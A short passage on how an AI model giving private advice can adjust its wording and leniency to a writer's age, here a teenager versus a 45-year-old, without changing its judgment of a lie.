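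A model also has more room to adapt to the writer when it gives private advice. It can answer the 16-year-old in simpler words, or suggest talking to their mother before the next concert, without changing its view of the lie. If it thinks a teenager deserves less blame, it can say so: "If you're still at school, I'd judge this less harshly." Both writers then learn what the verdict depends on, and the 45-year-old can see that the leniency doesn't apply to them.
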